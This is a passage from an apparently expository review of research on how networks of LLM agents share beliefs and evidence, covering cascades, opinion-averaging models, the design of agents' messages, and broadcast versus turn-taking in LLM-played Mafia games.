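Jain and Krishnamurthy tested this on the task of deciding from a person's posts whether he spreads hate speech. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, read the posts with 80% accuracy. They show two runs with different starting beliefs, one of which ended in a wrong cascade. In a version with six levels of severity, agents that started with a belief of 0.52 in the lowest level settled on it in nearly every case where the true level was higher. To delay the cascade, Jain and Krishnamurthy propose that agents share their private observations until the public belief is strong enough, and only then follow it. Since the Bayesian program does all the updating, these experiments show what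 rational agents would do with a language model's readings, but not how a language model itself responds to other agents' choices.

A much larger experiment, reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), adapted the 2006 Music Lab study, in which people downloaded unknown songs with or without seeing how popular they were. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in half of these groups the list was also sorted by popularity. The experiment covered 13 models, with 12,960 agents for each.

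Once agents could see the counts, groups running the same model ended up with different favourites. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models with the sorted list and for 12 with the unsorted list. On average, the agents' recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's downloads had when the list was unsorted, and four times as far when it was sorted. More capable models were less swayed by the counts, and GPT-5's shift was close to people's with the sorted list.

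The comparison with humans is rough because people heard real music and the agents read lyrics. Choosing a song also has no correct answer, and agents may reasonably treat popularity as a sign of what listeners like. Hashemi and colleagues therefore measured how strongly agents follow earlier choices, but not how much evidence is lost when they do.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) uses a working definition of a cascade for tasks with evidence, in which earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. It reports that models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, and attributes this to cascades. The agreement alone can't establish that, since copies of one model that read the same evidence would mostly agree without any contact. Distinguishing cascades from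 that kind of agreement requires a silent baseline, in which the agents don't communicate.

A builder can also test a single agent before assembling a society. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gives a model a symptom that points to one of two diagnoses with 66.7% probability, followed by the opinions of one to three clinicians who are each right 66.7% of the time. If the clinicians judged independently and all contradict the symptom, the correct probability for their diagnosis is 50% with one clinician, 67% with two and 80% with three. An agent that is much more confident in their diagnosis than this is giving the majority more weight than the evidence justifies.

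### Averaging beliefs over a network

In many societies, agents exchange views repeatedly instead of choosing once. The standard model for this is DeGroot averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs:

μₖ(t) = Σₗ aₗₖ μₗ(t − 1)

Here μₖ(t) is agent k's belief in round t, and aₗₖ is the weight that agent k gives to agent l. Each agent's weights add up to 1. If messages can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own belief, all the agents converge on

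Σₗ πₗ μₗ(0)

where πₗ is agent l's centrality, a measure of its influence that depends only on the weights. For example, suppose that agent 1 gives its own belief a weight of 80% and agent 2 gives its own 60%. Agent 1's centrality is then 2/3 and agent 2's is 1/3. If they start at 0.9 and 0.3, they converge on 0.7, and the gap between them shrinks to 40% of its size in every round. This 0.4 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, which sets the speed of convergence in larger networks too.

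Averaging is a poor way to pool independent evidence. If three agents give A a probability of 0.7 and two give it 0.3, the average is 0.54, but the correct belief is 0.70. With 60 agents at 0.7 and 40 at 0.3, the average is still 0.54, although the evidence for A is now overwhelming. The average also always lies between the lowest and highest beliefs, so if three agents all put the chance of a fault at 44%, averaging can never raise it to 81%.

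Two studies at ICASSP 2026, a signal processing conference, compared language models with such averaging models. In one, *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had 20 agents exchange written views on topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. Their instructions gave each agent a starting position (for, against or neutral) and a weight for its own opinion, usually 80% or 60%. A second model scored every message's attitude to the topic from −3 to 3.

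The agents usually reached consensus. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083, and it was twice as large when the prompts didn't specify the weights. The speed of convergence closely matched the eigenvalue formula. But the agents did not converge on the opinion that DeGroot's formula predicts. The formula's typical error was 0.32 on the same scale, and it correctly predicted whether the agents would end up for, against or neutral 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

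The topic affected the outcome more than the starting opinions did. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin stayed that way, while groups that started mostly in favour could switch to opposing it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval. Yazici and colleagues suspect that training biased the model on these topics. Agreement at the expected speed is therefore not evidence that the agents have combined their starting opinions.

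Later work changes the model to fit such behaviour. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness, so that agents keep returning partly to their initial opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted it to agents' deliberations up to round 7 and found that it predicted rounds 8 to 10 well. Stubbornness can't explain drift that is independent of the initial opinions, so *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a constant bias. These additions describe agents' behaviour more accurately, but they don't make the resulting consensus any better supported by evidence.

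### When new evidence keeps arriving

DeGroot's agents receive no evidence after the start. In non-Bayesian social learning, each agent gets a new private signal in every round and updates in two steps. First it applies Bayes' rule to its own signal x:

ψₖ(θ) ∝ Lₖ(x | θ) · μₖ(θ)

Then it combines the results with its neighbours':

μₖ(θ) ∝ Πₗ ψₗ(θ)^aₗₖ

Here θ is a possible answer, Lₖ(x | θ) is the probability of the signal x if θ is true, and ∝ means that the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. The second step is a weighted average of log-probabilities. It is "non-Bayesian" because the agent doesn't work out what evidence its neighbours' beliefs are based on, or whether it has counted that evidence before.

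Even so, all the agents eventually become certain of the true answer if four conditions hold. Information from every agent can reach every other, no single signal can settle the question, at least one agent can tell each false answer from the true one, and no agent rules out any answer at the start. Cascades don't occur, because every agent keeps adding its own signals and passes on its probabilities for all the answers instead of just its choice.

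This guarantee depends on signals arriving indefinitely. If five agents receive one signal each, three for A and two for B, and all give each other equal weight, they stop at 0.54, as DeGroot's agents do. Averaging divides the total log-odds by five, and no later signals make up for the loss. A hidden profile is such a case, because no new facts arrive during the discussion.

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, by Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, tested the model in the other ICASSP study. Networks of 12 and 23 agents had to identify a film from descriptive tags such as "crime" or "violence". The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received one tag, gave its probabilities for three films, saw its neighbours' probabilities and then revised its own. Firsova and her colleagues also showed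 gpt-oss-120b each tag separately to find out how it interpreted them, and used its answers to calculate what the theory predicts.

In the published charts, the agents' beliefs followed the predictions closely, and the gap between them didn't widen over the rounds. Both networks settled on the right film. This is better support than DeGroot's model received, but the test was also easier to pass, because the prompts took the agents through the theory's two steps one at a time and the agents exchanged numbers instead of prose. The right answer was *Pulp Fiction* in both networks, so agents biased towards that film would have appeared to learn.

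### Predicting a whole population

For large societies, it may be enough to predict what share of the agents will be right. Mean-field models do this by treating an agent's neighbours as a random sample of the population. (The Curie–Weiss model of majority-following, which a later section describes, also belongs to this family.) Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, sort agents into those that give the true answer, those that give a false one, and those that say they don't know. If there are only true and false answers and all agents have equally many neighbours, their equation reduces to

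dρ/dt = (1 − ρ) · A(ρ) − ρ · B(ρ)

where ρ is the share of truthful agents, A is the rate at which agents with a false answer switch to the true one, and B is the rate of switching the other way. Both rates depend on ρ because agents respond to what their neighbours say. The society settles where the two flows balance, at ρ = A / (A + B). To estimate the rates, Jain and colleagues use a standard model of choice from economics, in which the probability of each answer grows with a score for such things as the number of neighbours who support it.

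They fitted the equation to the first 150 interactions among 100 agents running Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The predicted and actual shares of truthful agents correlated at 0.90 on average, or 0.93 when they estimated the rates directly from the data without the choice model. In further experiments with 100 agents running Llama-3.1-8B, more agents ended up with the truth when the correct documents went to well-connected agents. Increasing the number of agents from 100 to 500 did not raise the share that ended up with the truth.

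*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the approach to agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Measurements of one agent were enough to predict whether a post would spread through a network, but only if they recorded how many accounts the agent followed as well as how many of those had shared the post. The agent's response also changed with the content of the post, so a builder can't use measurements from one topic for every other topic.

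### What the numbers leave out of a letter

Most of these models describe agents that exchange numbers or choices. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that classical models of opinion use only numbers and don't represent language. When agents exchange letters, the writer has to put a belief into words and the reader has to interpret them, and the belief can change at either step. "Probably faulty" might mean 60% to one agent and 90% to another. The reader also has information about the subject from its training, which may be why the Bitcoin discussions drifted in one direction whatever the agents' opening positions.

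Prose can also convey more than a number. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, agents could send an answer alone or with some text. On questions about passages from novels, the final share of truthful agents was 54% with answers alone, 63% with messages of up to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 70% with up to 100. The results with answers alone varied enormously, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the pattern was the same on the other two sets of questions.

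The most useful thing an agent can include with a probability is its source. If an agent writes only "70% faulty" to a reader who already knows of one instrument that reads faulty, the reader can't tell whether to stay at 0.70 or move to 0.84. If the agent instead writes "the instrument in hall 2 reads faulty, and I have no reading of my own", the reader can check whether it already has that reading.

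## Deciding what a letter should contain

An agent's letter can give its conclusion, its reasons, its confidence or the observation itself. Suppose again that every agent knows a machine has passed an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and that the agent in hall 2 also has an instrument that is right 70% of the time. That agent's best answer is "sound" whatever the instrument reads, because it should put the chance of a fault at 44% after a reading of "faulty" and at 12.5% after a reading of "sound".

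| Content | Letter if the instrument reads "faulty" | Letter if it reads "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Sound." | "Sound." |
| Answer with reasons | "Sound, because it passed the inspection." | "Sound, because it passed the inspection." |
| Answer with confidence | "Sound, but with a 44% chance of a fault." | "Sound, with a 12.5% chance of a fault." |
| Observation with source | "My instrument in hall 2 reads faulty." | "My instrument in hall 2 reads sound." |

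The reader can infer the instrument's reading only if the two letters differ. The bare answer is the same in both cases, so it contains no new evidence. The reason in the table is true and relevant, but the reader already knows it. Reasons help most when they include the evidence against the conclusion. "The inspection outweighs my instrument" would be more useful because it shows that the instrument's reading conflicts with the inspection.

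The reader can recover the reading from "44%" by dividing the odds in the letter (7 to 9) by the odds from the inspection alone (1 to 3). The result is 7/3, the weight of one "faulty" reading. This works only if the reader knows that the figure already includes the inspection and that the writer calculated correctly.

Sending an observation with its source avoids these problems. The reader can spot repeated reports and correct the observation with knowledge the writer lacks, for instance that the instrument in hall 2 often reads "faulty" in hot weather. However, the observation doesn't include the writer's judgement, so if only the writer knows that the instrument is right 70% of the time, the writer has to include that in the letter.

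### When a probability is not enough

Reporting probabilities is useless when facts matter only in combination, as with the error code and the manual. In a simpler example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen.

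The paper separates this kind of loss from the agents' own mistakes. It scores a prediction by its log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the true answer. It then defines the reporting loss as

Δ = R(reports) − R(evidence)

where R is the lowest average log loss that a perfect reasoner could achieve, either from the agents' exact probabilities or from all their evidence. For the connectors, Δ is ln 2, or 0.69, because even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. For the machine it is zero, since the reader can remove the repeated inspection from the agents' forecasts.

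The experiments used two versions of Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a small Gemma 4 model. In a harder version of the connector task, agents also had to compare capacities and temperatures. For all three models, the best rule for combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. The Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so their 16 errors came entirely from sending probabilities instead of specifications. In another task, the measured loss for Qwen3.5-27B was within 0.02 of the predicted loss at all nine values of Δ.

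Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, wrongly claiming as a general rule that agents who exchange only numbers can never gain information about the answer. They follow one agent's successive estimates but overlook that the numbers it receives depend on evidence it hasn't seen. With the machine, three agents who exchange nothing but "44%" can work out that the right figure is 81%.

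Their experiment still supports writing down reasons when the evidence is prose. Three agents running GPT-5.4-mini forecast the outcomes of 375 questions from the betting site Polymarket. All three received the same half of the retrieved documents, and each received a different part of the rest. They read each other's forecasts and reasons, then revised their own. They were right 77.9% of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points more than the strongest alternatives. Most of the gain disappeared when agents didn't share their reasons, or when all of them had the same documents.

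### Choosing which facts to send

An agent has to choose which facts to send, often without knowing which ones the reader needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* tests this with the error code and the manual of 16 or 64 entries described earlier. With a limit of 64 tokens for all messages, a program that sent as many entries as would fit led to 74 right answers out of 100, including lucky guesses. Qwen3.5-27B got 69 when it chose the entries itself, partly because its instructions advised it to send no more than five. When the agent with the code wrote first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. A letter should therefore include the information its writer needs, as well as the facts it has to share.

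Asking first is unnecessary if everything fits into one letter. When a program wrote the manual in a compact code, the whole manual fit within the 64 tokens, and Qwen3.5-27B answered all 50 sampled cases correctly with no question asked first.

Some models also failed to ask. Gemma left the error code out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first then gave 35 right answers, compared with 37 for sending part of the manual. Qwen3.5-9B made 18 errors across the protocols in which agents wrote in turn, all in cases where the code never reached the final reader. In 17 of these cases, the reader gave a probability of 0 or 1 when it should have said that it was missing the code.

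In these experiments, agents selected facts by number and a program copied the values into the messages, so an agent could leave a fact out but couldn't misquote it. An agent that writes freely can also misquote facts. Builders who keep observations in a database can prevent this by having a program copy the values in the same way.

### Mistaking a part for the total

A correctly copied number can still mislead if the letter doesn't explain what it measures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, using a benchmark where each problem has a true state s, a set D of possible decisions, and a reward R(s, d) for choosing decision d from D. Each agent i gets only a partial observation Oᵢ of the state. The agents talk, which can change their beliefs but not the state, until they settle on one decision, and they all receive the same reward.

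In two of the three tasks, a pair of agents plans a menu for two guests, and each agent sees only part of the ingredient list. In one of these tasks, each agent also has numerical ratings of how much one guest likes every dish. In the other, both agents have incomplete written descriptions of the guests. In the third task, three agents divide up ten jobs, and one of them, the leader, makes the final decision. Each agent knows its own resources and one portion of the team's common resources, and the agents have to add these portions up. Each task has 60 problems. The score is the reward as a percentage of the best possible reward, and a plan that exceeds the available resources scores zero.

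Every model ran inside the same reference agent, which works in four steps. It estimates the full state from its own observation and the discussion so far, proposes a plan, decides whether to accept the current proposal, and writes a message if it doesn't accept. The discussion lasts at most six rounds.

The table shows the scores for dividing up jobs without mathematical tools. The models date from 2025, and Wang and colleagues switched off their internal reasoning.

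| Model | All information, no discussion | All information, with discussion | Divided information, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

Discussion helped every model when its agents already had all the information, because agents noticed when a plan broke their own limits. Dividing the information then lowered scores by 5 to 34 points. For GLM-4.7 the two effects nearly cancel, so a reader who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that its agents communicated almost perfectly.

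On the numerical menus, GPT-5.1 scored almost as well when agents had to communicate (95.6) as when one agent had everything (96.7), but GPT-4.1-mini fell from 94.6 to 12.1. With written descriptions of the guests, GPT-5.1 also fell, from 90.7 to 56.0. Agents often believed they had more ingredients than they did, overestimating on average 28% to 56% of the quantities in the menu tasks, depending on the model. These errors explained only a small part of the losses.

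In one problem about dividing up jobs, the three agents had 63, 74 and 204 units of the common ingredients, 341 in total. The instructions told all three to add the portions together. A solver proposed a workable plan, but the first two agents rejected it because each mistook its own portion for the team's whole supply. The leader could see that its own portion was much larger, but still gave in. In a letter, "I hold 74 units, which you should add to yours" is harder to misread than "Ingredients: 74".

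Agents didn't always use the right plan even when they had it. When GPT-5.1 agents had access to the solver, the solver's last proposals would have scored 96.7 on average, but the agents' final decisions never matched those proposals exactly and scored 76.1.

### Asking for the missing evidence

If writers can't tell which of their facts matter, someone else can ask for them. In Consilience, the system by Babu and colleagues described earlier, a controller does this in five steps:

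1. The controller assesses the discussion from the agents' stated probabilities and the last message. Besides the warning signs mentioned earlier, it records the group's uncertainty and the length of the discussion. It suspects a premature consensus if, early on, the average belief in one answer exceeds 70% and the last message added little evidence.
2. The controller proposes one of its four requests. In the version with fixed rules, high confidence on weak recent evidence leads to a challenge, strong disagreement to a request for an explanation, and repetition to a request for a new fact. Otherwise the controller asks a quiet agent for evidence.
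3. After trying out every request from the same point in the discussion, the system keeps the proposed one if its result is close enough to the best, and otherwise uses the best one.
4. A request for a challenge or an explanation goes to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the average. A request for evidence goes to the agent that has written least. Everyone can read the reply, so the system chooses who writes but not who reads.
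5. The discussion ends when it reaches the maximum number of rounds, when a fixed stopping rule applies, or, in some versions, when the controller calls a vote. The fixed rules allow a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one answer has strong support, disagreement is low and the consensus doesn't look premature. The agents then vote, and their stated confidence breaks ties.

The controller cannot identify which private fact is missing. It can prompt the agent for "one new decision-relevant fact", but the agent still has to recognise one.

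"Close enough" in the third step has a statistical meaning. The system gives each state of the discussion a loss J, which rises with uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and premature consensus, and falls with new evidence. The regret of a request is the J that follows it minus the lowest J that any of the possible requests would have produced. Babu and colleagues run n practice discussions and sort the regrets of the controller's proposals in a given round. The threshold is the k-th smallest, with

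k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 19 practice discussions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest regret. In a new discussion that reaches the same round, the controller's proposal then has at least a 90% chance of staying within it. This technique is known as conformal calibration.

The guarantee requires the practice discussions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. The tasks must come from the same source, and the model, prompts and controller must stay the same. Even then, later rounds may violate the assumption, because replacing a request changes the discussion that follows. The guarantee also covers each round separately, not a whole discussion. Most importantly, it concerns J, not the truth, so a group can meet the threshold in every round and still choose the wrong answer. The system also has to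 try every request before it can calculate a regret, so it could simply use the best one each time.

The accuracy gains are therefore a better reason to use Consilience than the guarantee is. Besides its large gain on HiddenBench, Consilience with fixed rules scored 0.65 on travel-planning tasks that Babu and colleagues generated, compared with 0.50 for plain discussion. Its choice of writer seems to matter less than its requests. In a test with Qwen3-8B, letting agents write in a fixed order did about as well on one measure and slightly worse on another.

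Stopping a discussion early risks a wrong answer. In another test with the same model, two controllers whose discussions averaged almost ten rounds were right 83% of the time, while two that averaged three and five rounds were right about 64% of the time. But the controllers also differed in other ways, and on the travel tasks, the version that could call a vote early scored highest.

### The cost of length

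Agents could send everything instead of choosing, but their letters would fill the reader's context. If ten agents each send a 300-token letter to all the others, every agent receives 2,700 tokens per round. The model processes old letters again with each call, unless the program removes them.

Readers also make more mistakes with long or dense text. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Qwen3.5-27B received a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compact code and found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With a reasoning limit eight times as high, it found all 25. Asking for the entry first also gave 25 right answers, and the messages totaled 28 tokens instead of about 244. But with the agents' reasoning included, that exchange used about eight times as many tokens as reading the full manual under the lower reasoning limit.

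Summaries save space but may omit the decisive detail. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) had agents state every fact in the HiddenBench tasks, then gave a separate decision-maker a summary of limited length. The instructions for the summary were to keep every distinct piece of evidence. With Qwen2.5-7B, an old and small model, the decision-maker was right 51% of the time when given the summary and 91% when given only the private facts, word for word.

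HiddenBench can't show whether summaries should favour rare facts in general, because its shared facts are the misleading ones and leaving them out always helps. Imel and colleagues therefore wrote new tasks in which useful and misleading facts could each be either shared or private. In these tasks, keeping the rarest facts did no better than keeping random ones. Keeping the relevant facts worked better on average, but lost 20 to 32 points in ordinary hidden profiles, because misleading facts are relevant too. In one task, a supplier of hospital scanners had passed every electrical safety inspection but had taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions only the inspections is accurate and relevant, but it favours the wrong supplier. Results depended on whether the facts that were kept still favoured the right answer on balance.

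Naming sources can also mislead. In the same experiments, each fact carried a list of the agents who had stated it, and the decision-makers gave more weight to facts with long lists. Removing the lists raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, from 73% to 97% in ordinary hidden profiles. But when the widely held facts were the useful ones, removing the lists made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate. The lists showed how many agents had repeated a fact but not where it came from, so a letter should give a fact's origin once and not count the agents who have passed it on.

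The order of a letter's contents may also matter. When Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their evidence before recommending anything, decisions based on the transcript became 31 points more accurate with Llama-3.1-8B, but didn't measurably change with Qwen2.5-7B.

### A model letter

A system for finding security flaws in device software already has a strict rule for its agents' messages. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025), every finding must rest on the output of a tool or on the original files. If some of the evidence is missing, the agent has to mark its report as partial, explain why, and suggest what to check next. A letter from the agent in hall 2 to the agent in hall 1 could follow a similar rule:

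> Observed: At 9:40 the instrument in hall 2 read "faulty". Instruments of this type are right about 70% of the time.\
> Heard: At 9:50 the agent in hall 3 wrote that its instrument reads "faulty". I have not checked this.\
> Inferred: I put the chance of a fault at 64%, based on both readings and the inspection report we all have.\
> Missing: I don't have your instrument's reading. Please send it, even if it agrees with mine.

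If the instrument in hall 1 also reads "faulty", the reader can multiply the odds by another 7/3 and arrive at 81%. If the reader has already heard from hall 3 directly, it can see that this is the same reading. Without the second paragraph, it might count that reading twice and arrive at 91%. The letter as a whole is untested. An agent could still put a guess under "Observed", so a program should fill in that part from the instrument's record where it can.

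## Deciding who writes when, and to whom

What an agent writes depends on what it has already read. Under broadcast, all agents write at the same time and only then read each other's letters. Under turn-taking, they write one after another, so each agent can answer earlier letters immediately but can also just repeat them. The theory of cascades suggests that a group can lose most of its evidence through such repetition.

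Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, compared the two protocols in 7,416 games of Mafia, a party game in which most players try to identify their hidden opponents. Almost all players ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, with extended reasoning switched off.

### The rules of Mafia and the blind-chance scale

A few of the players are mafia and know each other's roles. The others are citizens, who know only their own role. Every day, each surviving player makes one public statement of up to 80 words, and then they all vote at once to remove one player. The program breaks ties at random and reveals the removed player's role and everyone's votes. Every night, the mafia remove one citizen. The citizens win if they remove all the mafia, and the mafia win if they outnumber the citizens.

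This differs from a hidden profile in two ways. The citizens don't start with private facts that would settle the question if they pooled them, so they have to judge from what others say, how they vote and who dies. And the mafia know the answer and want to hide it.

If m of the n surviving players are mafia, a vote that ignores everything players have said and done removes a mafia member with probability m/n. Huang and Xiao measure how far real votes depart from this with a number called the tilt, θ:

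logit(hit rate) = logit(m/n) + θ

"Logit" is another name for log-odds. With 3 mafia among 16 players, the blind hit rate is 0.19, or odds of 3 to 13. A tilt of +0.5 multiplies these odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises the hit rate to 0.28. With a negative tilt, the votes hit mafia less often than blind votes would. For each set of games, Huang and Xiao choose the θ that makes the recorded hits and misses most likely.

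This scale makes groups of different sizes comparable, even though m and n change as players leave. The effect of a small tilt adds up, because a game can last for n/2 votes. An increase of 0.1 on this scale from blind chance raises the citizens' chance of winning by about 5 percentage points with 3 mafia among 16 players, and by about 8 points with 7 among 100.

### Broadcast, turn-taking and silence

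Huang and Xiao ran Mafia games with the same role assignments under three protocols. Under broadcast, the program published the day's statements only after every player had written one. Under turn-taking, players spoke one at a time around a circle, starting from a random seat. In silent games, players only voted. The main comparison covers nine group compositions, from 2 mafia among 8 players to 5 among 46.

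Broadcast beat silence in all nine compositions, by 0.35 to 1.05 on the tilt scale. With 5 mafia among 46 players, the citizens won 70% of the broadcast games and 29% of the silent ones. The formula for blind votes gives a win rate of about 44% for random voting, so the silent groups did worse than chance. Silent groups had a negative tilt in six of the nine compositions. The mafia can coordinate by studying the published votes and can choose their victims. Citizens who had voted against a mafia member were more likely than other citizens to die that night. Part of broadcast's advantage therefore comes from undoing this damage, but in the 46-player games it also raised the citizens' win rate well above chance.

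Writing a statement also gives a player time to think, which might help even if nobody reads it. Huang and Xiao checked this by replacing the statement with a private planning turn, which didn't improve the results in either group they tested.

Turn-taking did worse than broadcast in seven of the nine compositions and better than silence in only three, although players made just as many statements. The table shows how the votes differed.

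| | Broadcast | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a landslide (at least 75% of votes against one player) | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Hits on mafia in landslides, relative to chance | 2.53 | 1.08 |
| Hits on mafia on other days, relative to chance | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Later statements that name the day's first speaker | 18% | 49% |
| Votes that remove the first speaker, relative to chance | 1.00 | 1.66 |

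Players agreed on a target equally often under both protocols, but under turn-taking their agreement was almost useless as evidence. An observer who saw only the votes couldn't have told which protocol had produced a landslide. Much of the discussion under turn-taking was about whoever had spoken first, usually a citizen. Players also copied each other. A citizen's chance of announcing "I am a citizen" rose from 0.5% to 41% once somebody else had done so, and a mafia member's rose from 0.03% to 24%.

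The copying affected what players said more than how they voted. In both protocols, about half of the votes went to the player whom the others had accused most that day. But under turn-taking, the accusations contained less independent judgement. Huang and Xiao present these patterns as associations in the records, since they didn't run experiments that changed only one factor, such as the first speaker.

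### How announcements gave the mafia away

In the first broadcast games, the citizens had an advantage that nobody had planned. On the first day, 91% of their statements included an announcement that they were citizens, compared with 30% of the mafia's statements. A player who made no announcement was therefore suspicious. If these rates hold in a game with 3 mafia among 16 players, the odds that such a player is mafia are

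(3/13) × (0.70/0.09) ≈ 1.8

or a probability of 64%, instead of 19% for a player picked at random. The first vote removed a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, when chance would have given about four.

Under turn-taking, the same habit helped the mafia, because it was informative only when they had to write without seeing it. In these first games, only 2% of mafia members announced that they were citizens if nobody had done so before them, but 39% did after hearing three announcements. The first vote fell on a mafia member in only one of 23 games.

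The advantage didn't last under broadcast either. After each game, agents learned everyone's role and rewrote their private strategy notes, which the next game's players inherited. Huang and Xiao call each game a generation. In the second and third generations, only 21% of citizens' first-day statements included an announcement, and the figure later settled at 13%. The mafia almost stopped making them. Only 4 of 935 later announcers were mafia, so an announcement nearly proved innocence. But most citizens no longer made one, so not making one was only weak evidence of guilt. In the example with 16 players, a player who made no announcement would now have a 21% chance of being mafia. The accuracy of first-day votes fell from three times chance to 1.2 times.

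Individual citizens did have a reason to keep quiet. Those who announced their role were 1.37 times as likely as expected to die that night. The danger was much greater for detectives, whom Huang and Xiao added to some games with 4 mafia among 26 players. A detective is a citizen who learns one player's true role every night, which is the closest thing in the study to a private observation. When detectives revealed themselves, the mafia killed them the following night in 40 of 46 cases. The citizens won 65% of games with a detective and 61% without one, a difference within the margin of error. If everyone had known and trusted the detective, the citizens should have won about 77%. A private letter to one other player might have been safer than a public statement, but the rules didn't allow private letters, and the detective couldn't have been sure that the recipient was a citizen.

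### Why inherited notes scored below blank ones

Huang and Xiao tested what the notes contributed by giving notes from the sixtieth generation to players in 40 new games, with 3 mafia among 16 players and no further rewriting. Other players faced the same 40 role assignments with blank notes. Under broadcast, the players with blank notes had a tilt of +1.36 and won 31 of the 40 games as citizens. Players with notes from earlier broadcast games scored 1.37 lower on average, which put them at about blind chance, and those with notes from silent games scored 1.25 lower. Players with five of the six sets of notes did clearly worse than those with blank notes. Players with the sixth set scored 0.51 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

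Fewer announcements explain some of this. Players with blank notes announced their role 95% of the time, while players with inherited notes did so between 2% and 24% of the time, even when the notes came from silent games, where nobody could announce anything. But inherited notes also made votes less accurate from the second day on, and the study doesn't establish why.

It isn't clear that the players stopped making announcements because they had learned that speaking was dangerous. Most notes didn't mention announcements until typically around the nineteenth generation, long after the players had stopped making them. Second-generation citizens whose notes didn't mention announcements made one only 19% of the time. Perhaps simply having a page of strategic advice in the context makes an agent more guarded. But 79% of citizens whose notes recommended announcements made them, so a builder could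 probably restore a useful habit by writing it into the notes.

The notes also obscured the effect of the protocol. Huang and Xiao gave the same notes to players under both protocols, and broadcast was clearly better than turn-taking only when the notes were blank. Builders whose agents keep notes from one task to the next should therefore compare protocols with and without the notes, and include a group with blank notes to check that experience helps at all.

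### When agents can read only part of what others write

In larger games, the statements no longer fit into an agent's context, so Huang and Xiao let each player read a random sample of them every day. The table shows the difference in tilt between these groups and silent ones.

| Statements read per day | 46 players, 5 mafia | 70 players, 6 mafia |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.23 | −0.47 |
| 12 | +0.39 | −0.30 |

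Only the −0.47 is clearly different from zero by itself. The drop from 46 to 70 players is also clear, at about 0.7 in both rows. The win counts are less consistent. Out of 40 games with 70 players, the citizens won 16 in silence, 10 when they read eight statements a day, and 18 when they read twelve. Citizens who read twelve statements therefore won no fewer games than silent ones, although their votes hit mafia less often.

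A small sample of statements is bound to be less useful in a large group. With 70 players and six mafia, a citizen who reads eight other players' statements on the first day has a 46% chance of reading none by the mafia. With 46 players and five mafia, the chance is 36%. This can explain why the statements helped less, but not why votes were worse than in silent groups. Overlong contexts probably didn't cause the deficit, because it was largest in the first ten days, when there was least to read. The result also comes from one series of 40 games for each condition, in which each generation inherited notes from the one before. In a different test, groups that had developed their notes while reading only four statements a day did no better than silent groups, so limited reading may also affect what agents learn.

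With 100 players, full broadcast was impossible. In a trial where players read 20 statements a day, one survivor's context exceeded the 200,000-token limit on day 38. Huang and Xiao estimate that reading everything would take about 330,000 tokens. A model with a longer context could make full broadcast possible. So could summarising old statements, though the summaries might lose details.

### Broadcast first, replies later

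These results all come from one small model, except for a series of 30 games in which the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 played the mafia. The citizens won less often in those games. A software fault also dropped parts of some agents' memories in 549 games, but broadcast still beats silence in all nine compositions when those 549 games are excluded.

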